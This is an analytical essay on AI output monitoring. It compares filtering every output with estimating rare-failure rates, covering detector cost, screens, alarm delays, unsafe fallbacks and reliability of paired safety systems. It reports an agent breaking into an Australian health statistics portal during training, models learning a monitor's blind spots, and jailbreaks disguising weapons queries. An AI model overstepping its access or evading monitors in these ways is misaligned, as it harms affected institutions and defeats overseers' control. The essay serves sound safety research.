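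The table shows how much extra compute each detector needs, as a multiple of the compute used to produce the year's outputs. The third column is for a filter that first picks out 1% of outputs with a screen that uses almost no compute, then runs the detector only on those.

| Cost of one check (c) | Filter on every output | Filter behind a 1% screen | Estimate from 65,536 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
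| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.00008 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 6.6 |

Suppose a company will add 20% to its computing bill for safety, which is roughly what some AI companies' more expensive monitoring has cost. It can then filter every output with a detector that uses up to 0.2 times the compute needed to produce an output, or estimate the rate of rare failures with a detector that uses up to about 3,000 times the compute needed to produce an output. ARC's assumption about cost is reasonable for detectors between those limits. If a screen first picks out 1% of outputs for the detector to check, the limit for filtering rises from 0.2 to 20, so the company can also filter with some of the detectors in that range.

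Slow checks also limit the estimate. If each check needed a week of laboratory experiments, 65,536 checks would take about 1,250 years of laboratory time. The estimate makes far fewer calls than the filter only if its method works much better than naive sampling. Naive sampling would need about 300 million runs for a 95% chance of finding a catastrophe with a probability of 10⁻⁸, so the filter would make only about three times as many calls as the estimate.

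### A cheap screen in front of a costly detector

In two-stage checking, a cheap screen reads every output and passes the suspicious ones to the full detector. Let r be the screen's recall, meaning the fraction of catastrophic outputs that it passes on, and let m be the full detector's miss rate on the catastrophes it receives. The system catches a catastrophe only if both stages respond to it, which has probability r(1 − m). The total miss rate is therefore

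1 − r(1 − m).

With r = 0.99 and m = 10⁻³, the total miss rate is 1 − 0.99 × 0.999, or about 1.1%. Almost all of this comes from the screen, and even a perfect second stage would only reduce it to 1%. The engineering assistant caused 0.01 catastrophes a year when the full detector checked every output. With the screen in front of the detector, it causes 0.11, and the chance of at least one in a given year rises from about 1% to about 10%. A developer who wants to keep the total miss rate near one in a thousand needs a lightweight screen that is about as reliable as the full detector.

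The average compute per output is c₁ + fc₂, where c₁ is the compute the screen uses, c₂ is the compute the full detector uses and f is the fraction of outputs that the screen passes on. Developers can increase r, the fraction of catastrophes passed on, by lowering the screen's threshold, but that also increases f. Passing on a random 5% of outputs would catch about 5% of catastrophes, so a screen is useful only if r is far higher than f. The screen can have many false alarms, because each one leads to a check by the full detector instead of a refusal.

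Adding stages makes a screening system miss more real cases if a case has to get through all of them before anyone acts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers, starting with classifiers that read the model's internal values and ending with an automated investigation, followed by a human response. If, for illustration, each of the five steps passed on 99% of the real cases it received, the system would miss 4.9% of all real cases.

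### What companies spend on checking

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures. It has developed filters to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two language models trained for this purpose, one to read the user's request and another to read the answer as it appears. After each token, the second model scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold.

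The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the share of real-world requests that the system refused by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the guarded system refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the compute the system needs, although their first change increased it. Attackers had found ways to make the model disguise its answers, for example by referring to chemicals as food flavourings. The classifier that received only the answer couldn't detect the disguised meaning. The researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with a single one that checks the answer together with the request, which took 50% more compute.

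They then put a smaller model in front of the second classifier as a screen. The screen cost about a third as much to run and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the cost formula, the combined cost is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43% of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. The screen accounts for 77% of that combined cost.

Finally, they replaced the screen with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal values. The model has already calculated these values to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. On a month of Claude's real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The added computation therefore falls from 43% to about 5.5% of what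 running the second classifier on everything would require, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving they report.

Their final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation used about a quarter of the guarded model's compute, as the 2025 system did, the new one uses less than 1%. The new system would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But the researchers' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement doesn't come from the new design.

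For harms of this kind, checking every output while the model is writing it takes little compute. It is harder to say how reliable the checks are. In about 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, people trying to break the final system found one attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions, and none that worked on all eight. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to attack, but it is a count of successful attack strategies, so it doesn't give the miss rate m.

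The closest figure to a screen's recall comes from a test of the probe on recorded jailbreak attempts. Used alone, with a threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. The true miss rate could be higher, because some attacks may have failed without the probe. But a probe used as a screen can have a lower threshold and should miss fewer. An r of 0.99 therefore seems a reasonable guess for a good screen in a well-studied area. Cyberattacks may be harder to screen for. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method that Google DeepMind tested in that area.

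OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a detector that uses more compute, is a language model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that this reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches, which adds up to about 19% to the compute used for everything else. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall select what the Safety Reasoner reviews. For image generation and the video generator Sora 2, the Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time.

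More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a detector more accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model had to apply several policies to the same content and scored only if it got all of them right. The Safety Reasoner succeeded 52.2% of the time, and the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. According to the report, a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform the open version of the Safety Reasoner.

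### Verdicts that arrive late

A company can also show the output first and finish checking it afterwards. OpenAI sometimes does this with the Safety Reasoner so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI can then intervene if the check finds something unsafe. Premise 2 is false for a system like this, even if the detector eventually examines every output.

Even a short delay between flagging an answer and stopping it can let harmful content through. In Anthropic's tests of an early version of its classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to an error in the surrounding software, which sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

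The delays are much longer when the detector has to investigate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its most capable models during training and testing. Classifiers read the model's internal values at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. These examine what the model did with its tools, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored, although this varies a lot between workloads.

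OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitor detecting something concerning. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, this delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. The monitor can also pause a job without waiting for staff.

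If every step took as long as OpenAI's targets allow, a model could keep working for just over an hour after the monitor first detected a problem. An agent that wrote 100 tokens a second would produce 3,500 tokens in the last 35 seconds, enough for many commands. These figures are for research jobs. According to the news report, OpenAI's customer services have separate shutdown arrangements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also describes keeping models in isolated environments during research. Isolation limits what a model can do before anyone stops it, so the company isn't relying on the monitor to be fast enough.

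A late verdict still has some value. The engineering assistant produces about 114,000 outputs an hour, so at one catastrophe per 100 million outputs, a second catastrophe during a one-hour delay is very unlikely. If developers shut the assistant down after the first one, they would expect about one catastrophe in a year instead of ten. But the verdict would come too late to prevent the first catastrophe unless it took more than an hour to unfold, and this limitation matters most when the harm is irreversible.

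### Which harms are too costly to check for

ARC's reply about cost is weak for harms like those Anthropic's classifiers are trained to detect. Weapons information has recognisable subject matter, and developers can collect or generate many examples of harmful and harmless requests, train a classifier that is cheap to run, and then pay people to try to get past it. A company with such a classifier could hardly argue that running it on everything was too expensive.

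Nobody has examples of real doomsday devices to train a screen on. The danger in an engineering plan might also come from the way harmless-looking parts work together, so a screen that looked for suspicious subjects could miss it. If the screen instead sent the full detector every plan complicated enough to be dangerous, f could be close to 1. The detector would then have to carry out ARC's long investigation on nearly every plan, and the screen would save almost nothing.

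A probe might instead look for signs in the assistant's internal activations that it intended harm. But developers would need examples of such intent, and a deceptive model might learn to hide it. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out that the Anthropic and Google DeepMind systems both target misuse by people and do not address the possibility that a model could learn to evade its probe during training.

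ARC's example is less favourable to the reply on timing, because the assistant only suggests an action. People may need months to carry out an engineering project, so they could wait a week for a check before building. But an agent that runs commands on a computer could do the harm in seconds, and a week's wait between commands would make it useless for most jobs.

A company could also use the assistant less. If checking an output takes 1,000 times as much compute as producing it, the compute for a billion unchecked outputs can produce about a million checked ones. That reduction would be far too large for ordinary office work, but a million carefully checked engineering designs might still be very valuable. Filtering would then require only about 15 times as many checks as an estimate with 65,536 runs. So whether filtering takes too much compute depends partly on how much the company insists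 on using the assistant, and competition may push it to use the assistant heavily.

### A costly detector is also hard to estimate through

The compute comparison so far assumes that researchers estimate p by running the detector on samples. ARC hopes to estimate it without samples, but a detector that needs a lot of compute creates a different problem for the methods ARC proposed in 2024.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats M and C as one large neural network that takes a request and returns 0 or 1. Each layer of the network transforms the values it receives from the layer before. ARC's method starts with the distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of values after the first layer. It uses that result to approximate the distribution after the second layer, and continues this way to the output. The estimate of p is the probability that the final distribution gives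 to 1. The method therefore has to go through every layer of both M and C.

Another commenter on ARC's post applied this to a detector that makes a great many inferences. Suppose M answers in a single pass through 100 layers, while a 50-layer detector writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning about the answer. The detector then adds 500,000 layers to the calculation, and the method makes an approximation at each one. That many approximations could ruin the estimate, even without the abrupt jumps between tokens that worried the other commenter.

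ARC gives an example of how the approximations can go wrong. It uses a function h that returns 0 or 1 in a way that looks random. The first layer calculates h(x) and passes it on with x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and returns 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of returning 1 is 1. But the method doesn't keep track of how the first result was calculated, so it treats the two results as independent coin tosses and estimates the probability as 0.5.

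Detectors could easily cause errors of this kind, because an obvious way to check M's work is to repeat part of it. If the detector recalculated the load on a bridge and raised an alarm when its answer differed from M's, the method might predict frequent disagreements where there were none. These wrongly predicted alarms would then hide a true flag rate of one in a billion.

The commenter also worried about how much compute the estimate would take. Tracking how the values in every pair of layers are related could take about as much compute as training M, even if researchers ignored C. Including a C much larger than M would take more. The estimate would then lose much of its advantage over the filter.

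ARC's side replied that the estimates only need to avoid getting much worse as the calculation gets longer. A model's reasoning stays coherent as it writes more, which suggests that something keeps it stable, and a good estimation method would have to capture that. The method would probably have to describe general features of the reasoning instead of the values in each layer. To limit the computation, ARC hoped to track only the relationships that training had selected for in M and to treat the rest as random. It also expected some of the relevant facts to appear in the text that a detector's component models pass to one another, where they might be easier to follow than facts hidden inside a network.

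These were still hopes when ARC wrote its post, in which it describes the layer-by-layer approach as fundamentally flawed and reports that its experiments had not yet beaten importance sampling. When the commenter doubted that the plan would succeed, ARC's side agreed that it was not very likely that everything would work out as hoped. For now, the 15,000-fold saving therefore applies only to methods that treat the detector as a black box and run it on samples.

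## Unsafe blocking and irreversible harm

A filter that checks every output in time can still do harm by blocking one. Premise 3 of the objection assumes that blocking is always safe, but the Alignment Research Center warns in a footnote that filtering M's outputs in a high-stakes situation might itself be catastrophic if there is no safe fallback. Defenders of estimation can also argue that some harms are irreversible, so even one catastrophe that the detector misses or reports too late is too many. This is a separate problem from unsafe blocking, which arises when the detector flags an output.

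### When there is no safe fallback

ARC gives no example of unsafe blocking. Its engineering assistant is a poor example because if the filter blocks a bridge design, the engineers can wait, ask for another design or draw one themselves. A chat model's refusal usually does even less harm. It can hurt somebody who urgently needs to know which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but that person can normally find the answer elsewhere.

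When a controller must act within seconds, blocking a command can itself cause harm. Suppose an AI system is trying to bring a stalled aircraft back to level flight, and the filter blocks its next command. The aircraft might repeat the last command, switch to a simpler autopilot or hand control to the pilots, and any of these could be fatal at the wrong moment.

Safety engineers have long studied this difference. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, begin with Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has two protection systems. One runs on about 100,000 lines of software, the other is simpler and hard-wired, and either can shut the reactor down. An unnecessary shutdown costs money but leaves the reactor in a safe state. Aircraft in flight have no equivalent safe state, so for them the paper analyses "monitored architectures",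 in which one component performs the whole function and a monitor watches it. When the monitor raises an alarm, other aircraft systems stop using that component's output.

A runtime filter works the same way. The monitor turns a malfunction into a loss of function, which can still be dangerous, so a larger system has to compensate for the loss. Aircraft designers can often arrange this because aircraft already have several engines and several sources of air data. A company that uses M because nothing else can do the job has no such backup.

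### How harmless the fallback has to be

Let H be the harm done by a catastrophe, and let h be the average harm done by using the fallback when the detector flags an output. Blocking flagged outputs prevents q(1 − m)H of harm per output on average and causes ph. It therefore reduces expected harm only if

h / H < q(1 − m) / p.

The right-hand side is the fraction of flags that are real catastrophes. In the running example, about ten of the 10,010 flags a year are real, so blocking helps only if the fallback is less than about a thousandth as harmful as a real catastrophe.

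Refusing a bridge design easily meets that condition when the alternative is a doomsday device, but a flight controller's fallback might not. Suppose the catastrophe is a crash, and using the fallback causes an equally bad crash in 1% of flagged cases. The filter would prevent about ten crashes a year and cause about 100. If the fallback caused a crash in only one flagged case in 100,000, the filter would reduce crashes from ten a year to about 0.11. The fallback would cause about 0.1 of those and the detector's misses only 0.01, so a lower miss rate would hardly make the aircraft safer.

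The condition is much easier to meet if false alarms are rare. If the false alarm rate fell from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, the detector would raise about one false alarm a year, and roughly nine in ten flags would be correct. The fallback would then need to be only slightly less harmful than a catastrophe.

So the failure of premise 3 doesn't automatically give developers a reason to estimate p. In the running example, nearly all flags are false alarms, and a million test runs would produce about ten flags, so developers could measure p by naive sampling, without a new estimation method. Knowing how often the system would need its fallback would be useful, but they would do better to reduce the false alarms or build a safer fallback.

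The case for estimating rare failures is stronger when every available fallback is as bad as the command the filter would block, because even a perfect detector cannot help at that moment. The developers then need a model that almost never proposes such a command, or they must keep AI out of the job. To judge whether the probability q of such a proposal is low enough, they would want an estimate, and the detector used to produce it would still need a false alarm rate well below q.

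### Failing to act and acting wrongly

Littlewood and Rushby distinguish failures of omission, in which a safety system does not act when it should, from failures of commission, in which it acts when it should not. A detector's misses are failures of omission and its false alarms are failures of commission. The risk of a monitored system per unit of time is

c₁r₁ + c₂r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are the rates of the two kinds of failure, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of one failure of each kind. For the engineering assistant, r₁ is 0.01 a year and r₂ is about 10,000 a year. The system without a monitor has no r₂ at all, so the whole of the second term is a risk that the monitor brings with it.

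For this reason Littlewood and Rushby can set a stricter standard for wrong alarms than for misses. They want monitors so simple that engineers can plausibly claim they contain no relevant fault, and they measure doubt about that claim as a probability. If the probability of a fault that causes misses is one in a thousand, the monitor already reduces the risk a great deal. For faults that cause wrong alarms they suggest one in a million, unless a wrong alarm does little harm or failure-free testing shows that even a faulty monitor would rarely raise one. Nobody could plausibly claim that ARC's examiner has no such faults, because it has to judge unfamiliar engineering plans.

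American Airlines Flight 903 shows the harm an alarm can do at the wrong moment. On 12 May 1997 the aircraft, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly. Its monitoring software treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as physically implausible, so when the sensors correctly reported faster rolls, it registered a failed data connection and reset the connection. The cockpit displays went blank for a while as the pilots were trying to recover.

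Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did what its designers had specified. But the designers had chosen a poor sign of a failed connection, and the emergency itself produced that sign. A catastrophe detector could have the same problem. If it flags any action it can't assess, it may raise more false alarms in emergencies, when M has to propose unusual actions and the fallback is most dangerous. Developers who measured h in ordinary conditions would then underestimate it.

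Making alarms rarer can be dangerous too. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled pumping between the tanks was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its output only when both of the aircraft's fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

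They suggest that a better monitor would have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. It would have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight, when a false alarm would only have sent the pilots through their standard checks. AI developers can sometimes check earlier too. If the detector examines a plan before M starts to carry it out, the fallback can be to send the plan back for revision. A detector that examines only the last command may leave only a few seconds to choose between much worse options. Sudden emergencies leave no time for planning, so checking earlier would not make every fallback safe.

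### The chance of even one miss

Now suppose the fallback is perfectly safe. Each output still has a probability qm of being a catastrophe that the detector misses. If outputs are independent, the chance that N of them include no such catastrophe is (1 − qm)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − qm)ᴺ,

which is very close to 1 − e^(−qmN) when qm is small. The table applies this to the running example, with different miss rates.

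| Miss rate (m) | Expected uncaught catastrophes a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 10 | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A detector that misses a tenth of catastrophes removes 90% of the harm if each catastrophe does limited damage. If the first one destroys everything, only the chance of at least one matters. If there would be ten catastrophes a year on average without the detector, it reduces that chance from nearly 100% to 63% in the first year, but barely reduces it over ten years. Keeping the chance below 1% for a century would require a miss rate of about one in 100,000.

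Uncertainty about the detector can matter more than its expected performance. Suppose developers are 90% confident that m is one in a thousand, but think there is a 10% chance that the model has found a blind spot and the detector will miss everything. The chance of an uncaught catastrophe within a year is then about 11%, nearly all of it from the possible blind spot.

### Why irreversibility does not settle the matter

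Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, write that an AI agent could do harm in a single run, for example by deleting a company's live database, leaking sensitive data, making an irreversible payment or taking an action that gains it power. They conclude that safe deployment requires estimating the probabilities of even very rare failures, because these add up in large-scale use.

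The examples alone don't support estimation over filtering. If a deletion can't be undone, that is a strong reason to check the command before the agent runs it, which a filter does. Irreversibility rules out waiting for the harm and repairing it afterwards, but it favours estimation over filtering only if the detector sometimes misses catastrophes or reports them late.

Missed catastrophes support the case for estimation only indirectly, because an estimate of the flag rate p leaves them out too. The remaining risk depends on qm, the catastrophe rate times the miss rate, so developers can reduce it by lowering q even if they can't improve the detector. If false alarms are negligible and developers know m, they can also calculate the rate of uncaught catastrophes from p, since qm = pm/(1 − m). With m = 0.1, there is one uncaught catastrophe for every nine the detector flags. A reliable estimate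 of p could therefore warn developers about the catastrophes they won't catch, as long as the miss rate measured in testing holds in deployment.

A defender of the filter can answer that it gives the same warning. With m = 0.1, the detector has a 90% chance of catching the first catastrophe the assistant attempts. If the developers recognise that flag as real and shut the assistant down permanently, the chance of an uncaught catastrophe is about 10%, compared with the 63% in the table for a full year of use. With m = 0.001, it is about 0.1%.

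This is a good answer for a detector with a low miss rate and few false alarms. At the running example's false alarm rate, staff would have to recognise the real catastrophe among roughly a thousand harmless flagged outputs. They would also have to be willing to give up the assistant. And if the failure could end human life, a 10% chance of learning too late is unacceptable, so developers would want evidence about q before the model's first real output.

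### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021) gives a way to tell when late detection is good enough. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions and care instead about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In such a situation, no AI system can corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people, so there is time to correct bad behaviour before it does irreversible damage.

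In the formal version, an AI system makes T decisions in sequence. Let ρ be the largest difference in value that one decision can make, assuming the system acts as its developers want in every later decision. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before training on a decision's data can affect what the system does. Christiano aims to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to at most a constant times ρk√T. If the constant is 1, the loss over 10,000 decisions is at most 100ρk, or 0.01ρk per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most 1,000ρk, or 0.001ρk per decision. The system keeps making mistakes whenever its inputs change, but retraining reduces the average loss per decision over time.

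Christiano admits that the mathematical guarantee holds only for a simpler class of training problems than those of neural networks, and that the argument for neural networks is heuristic. The argument also assumes that developers can score decisions well enough to train on them. Still, the objection to estimation is strongest in these low-stakes cases, because developers don't need to catch a bad output before it takes effect. A detector that reports a week late is enough, since one bad decision does little harm and the report becomes training data. Developers don't need to know whether a particular failure happens once in a million runs or once in a billion.

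The bound becomes useless when ρ is as large as everything people hope to gain or protect. A single doomsday device would cause all the loss the bound allows, and nobody would be left to retrain the assistant. ARC defines a catastrophe as something that must never occur, which puts its problem in this high-stakes category. The objection can still hold there, but only if the detector misses almost nothing, finishes in time and has a safe fallback. Christiano divides the alignment problem roughly into the low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. He started with low stakes because he could define them and did not quite know how to formulate catastrophes. Researchers who estimate rare failures use the detector to define catastrophes.

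An action can be irreversible without being high-stakes. Nobody can retrieve leaked data, but societies survive a leak from one company and may accept a low rate of such leaks. The stakes also depend on the system's surroundings. Backups make a deleted database recoverable, and a spending limit or a day's delay can similarly limit the harm from payments. Such measures reduce ρ and therefore the need for a perfect filter or a very precise estimate.

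Safeguards don't make every risk small. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Things could still go badly wrong there if people understood none of the pieces. A detector that examined outputs one at a time might flag none of them, in which case the filter would block nothing and the estimate of p would be reassuringly low.

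### A breach discovered eight weeks later

A 2026 incident in Australia was discovered late but did little damage. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

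After reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, and staff there first saw the message the next day, almost three months after the breach.

The effects were limited. OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept any access. The agent had read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The deputy prime minister described the information the agent reached as "not particularly sensitive",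 and it has since become public. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The prime minister said there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

In Christiano's terms, the delay k was very long but the damage from this one decision was small, so OpenAI and the government could still respond usefully after 54 days. The same delay would be disastrous for the assistant in the running example. It produces about 148 million outputs in 54 days, with an average of 1.5 catastrophes among them and about a 77% chance of at least one. However accurate a detector was, if it reported only after 54 days, it would be too late to prevent them.

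The breach also shows that estimating the risk by running the model can itself cause harm. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that its models accessed the government websites during internal training and evaluation, so the harm came before any release. Naive sampling requires running the model many times, and importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common. Testers can safely discard a dangerous suggestion from ARC's engineering assistant, but an agent that carries out its own commands can do irreversible harm during the test unless they isolate it from the outside world.

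## What must be known before release

When a company decides whether to release a model, the filter has not yet checked any real outputs. If that decision depends on how often the model attempts a catastrophe, an estimate of that frequency may have a use that premise 4 of the objection rules out.

### Working backwards from an acceptable risk

Suppose the company will release the engineering assistant only if there is at most a 1% chance of an uncaught catastrophe within a year. When the risk is this small, the chance of at least one is almost equal to the expected number, 10⁹ × qm. The company therefore needs

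qm ≤ 0.01 / 10⁹ = 10⁻¹¹.

If the detector misses one catastrophe in a thousand, q can be at most 10⁻⁸. The running example assumes q is that low, but a real company would have to show it. By the rule of three, that would take 300 million test runs without a catastrophe.

| Miss rate (m) | Highest acceptable q | Clean test runs needed | Time the assistant takes to produce that many outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
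| 1 (no filter) | 10⁻¹¹ | 300 billion | 300 years |
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 30 years |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 3 years |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 110 days |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 11 days |

The last column would be the same for a busier assistant. An assistant that produced ten times as many outputs would have to be ten times safer per output, so its test would need ten times as many runs. It could produce those runs in the same 110 days.

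If the detector misses one catastrophe in a thousand, the test would use about 30% of the compute that the assistant needs for a year's work, plus whatever the checks take. That is a lot, but not absurd for a company that already uses 20% for monitoring. A very good detector weakens the case for new estimation methods for a reason missing from the objection: it relaxes the standard for the model enough for naive sampling to verify that the model meets it. The new methods matter more when the detector misses at least one catastrophe in a hundred, since a clean test would then need several years' worth of outputs.

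At a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, the test's 300 million runs would produce about 3,000 false alarms, and staff would have to investigate every one before they could call the test clean. Estimating the flag rate p instead would not spare them this work, because the same false alarms would dominate the estimate.

### Demands on a protection system

Safety engineers make the same calculation for protection systems, such as the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. They call each occasion when the system must act a "demand". The accident rate is the rate of demands multiplied by the probability that the system fails on a demand. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the software-based protection system at Sizewell B was allowed no more than one failure per thousand demands. A system that just met this standard would fail about once in a thousand years if a reactor made one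 demand a year, but about once in three years if it made one a day.

For the runtime filter, every catastrophic output is a demand, and the miss rate m is the probability of failure on demand. Estimating q means estimating the demand rate, which engineers want to know even when the protection system is excellent.

The multiplication is exact as long as m is the detector's miss rate on the catastrophes this particular model produces. The result can be badly wrong if developers use a miss rate they measured on other catastrophes.

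### When engineers may multiply

A similar mistake is possible when a plant has two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut it down. Littlewood and Rushby warn against assuming that if each channel fails on one demand in a thousand, both will fail on only one in a million. Experiments have shown that programs built by separate teams don't fail independently, because some demands are harder than others. When one channel fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too.

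Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of demands are hard, that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither ever fails on the rest. Each channel fails on one demand in a thousand overall. Both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the one in a million that simple multiplication gives. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

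where θ_A and θ_B describe how likely each channel is to fail on a particular demand. The covariance is positive if the demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. Testing each channel separately doesn't reveal it.

Littlewood and Rushby found an arrangement in which engineers can do without the covariance. Channel A is a complex system that fails on a demand with probability p_A. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it would never fail however long it ran, and p_B is the probability that it is not. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. Whether A fails on today's demand gives no information about whether B has a fault somewhere in its design, so for known values of p_A and p_B,

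P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

This works only if perfection is a property of the whole channel, doesn't vary between demands, and rules out failure on all of them. A mathematical proof that the software meets its specification is good evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be wrong. The two channels must also share very little machinery. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) likewise restricts the product to special cases in which B is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

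In practice assessors don't know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the designers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common fault defeats both, which makes the bound roughly C + p_A × p_B. They think assessors could plausibly put C as low as 10⁻⁷ but suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value. The lowest p_A that random testing can feasibly establish is about 10⁻⁴. With that and an illustrative p_B of 10⁻³, the product is only 10⁻⁷, so nearly all of the cautious bound of about 10⁻⁵ comes from the possibility of a common fault.

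### Why the model and the detector may fail together

ARC's examiner is far too complex to serve as the simple channel. Developers would also struggle to justify a C anywhere near 10⁻⁵, because the examiner and the assistant may have learned from much the same data. For example, the assistant might recommend a new coating without detecting that it gives off an undocumented poison, and an examiner with the same gap in its training data would approve it.

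Testing can make the overlap worse. Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each of two programs more reliable but may make them less diverse. Something similar could happen if developers use the catastrophes the detector finds to fix the assistant.

For example, suppose 99% of the assistant's catastrophes are of an obvious kind, which the detector misses once in 10,000 cases, and 1% are of a subtle kind, which it always misses. Overall, m is about 1%, so if q is 10⁻⁸, the rate of uncaught catastrophes is about 10⁻¹⁰. The developers then train the assistant until it no longer produces the obvious kind. This reduces q a hundredfold, to 10⁻¹⁰, but m rises to 1 because only the subtle kind is left. The rate of uncaught catastrophes is still about 10⁻¹⁰. Anyone who multiplied the new q by the old m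 would get 10⁻¹² and conclude that the assistant easily met the company's target of 10⁻¹¹, when the true rate is about ten times the target.

A capable model may also cause the overlap, since OpenAI has found that a model working on long tasks can learn an approval system's blind spots and use them to get around the system.

### Certifying the detector and ignoring the model

The objector can answer that the company should certify the detector and stop worrying about the model. This would be more practical because the company updates its models often and would have to estimate q again after each update, whereas one certified detector might be usable for years.

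The two-channel result supports this answer for very simple filters. Suppose engineers are 99.9% sure that a filter is perfect. Then the chance that any catastrophe gets through in a year is at most 0.1%, however many the model attempts, which meets the company's 1% target. A fixed limit on payments or a rule that blocks one forbidden token could be a filter of this kind. For harms that such a simple check can define, the objection succeeds and the company can leave q out of its decision.

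A detector that misses very few catastrophes doesn't give the company the same freedom. If the company knows nothing about the model, it has to allow for q being close to 1, so m would have to be below 10⁻¹¹. By the rule of three, showing this would take 300 billion examples of catastrophes, and the detector would have to catch them all. If the testers also ran a clean test of the model with 30,000 runs, that would put q below 10⁻⁴ and reduce the requirement to 30 million examples. Even showing that m is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 examples, such as designs for doomsday devices, and nobody has that many.

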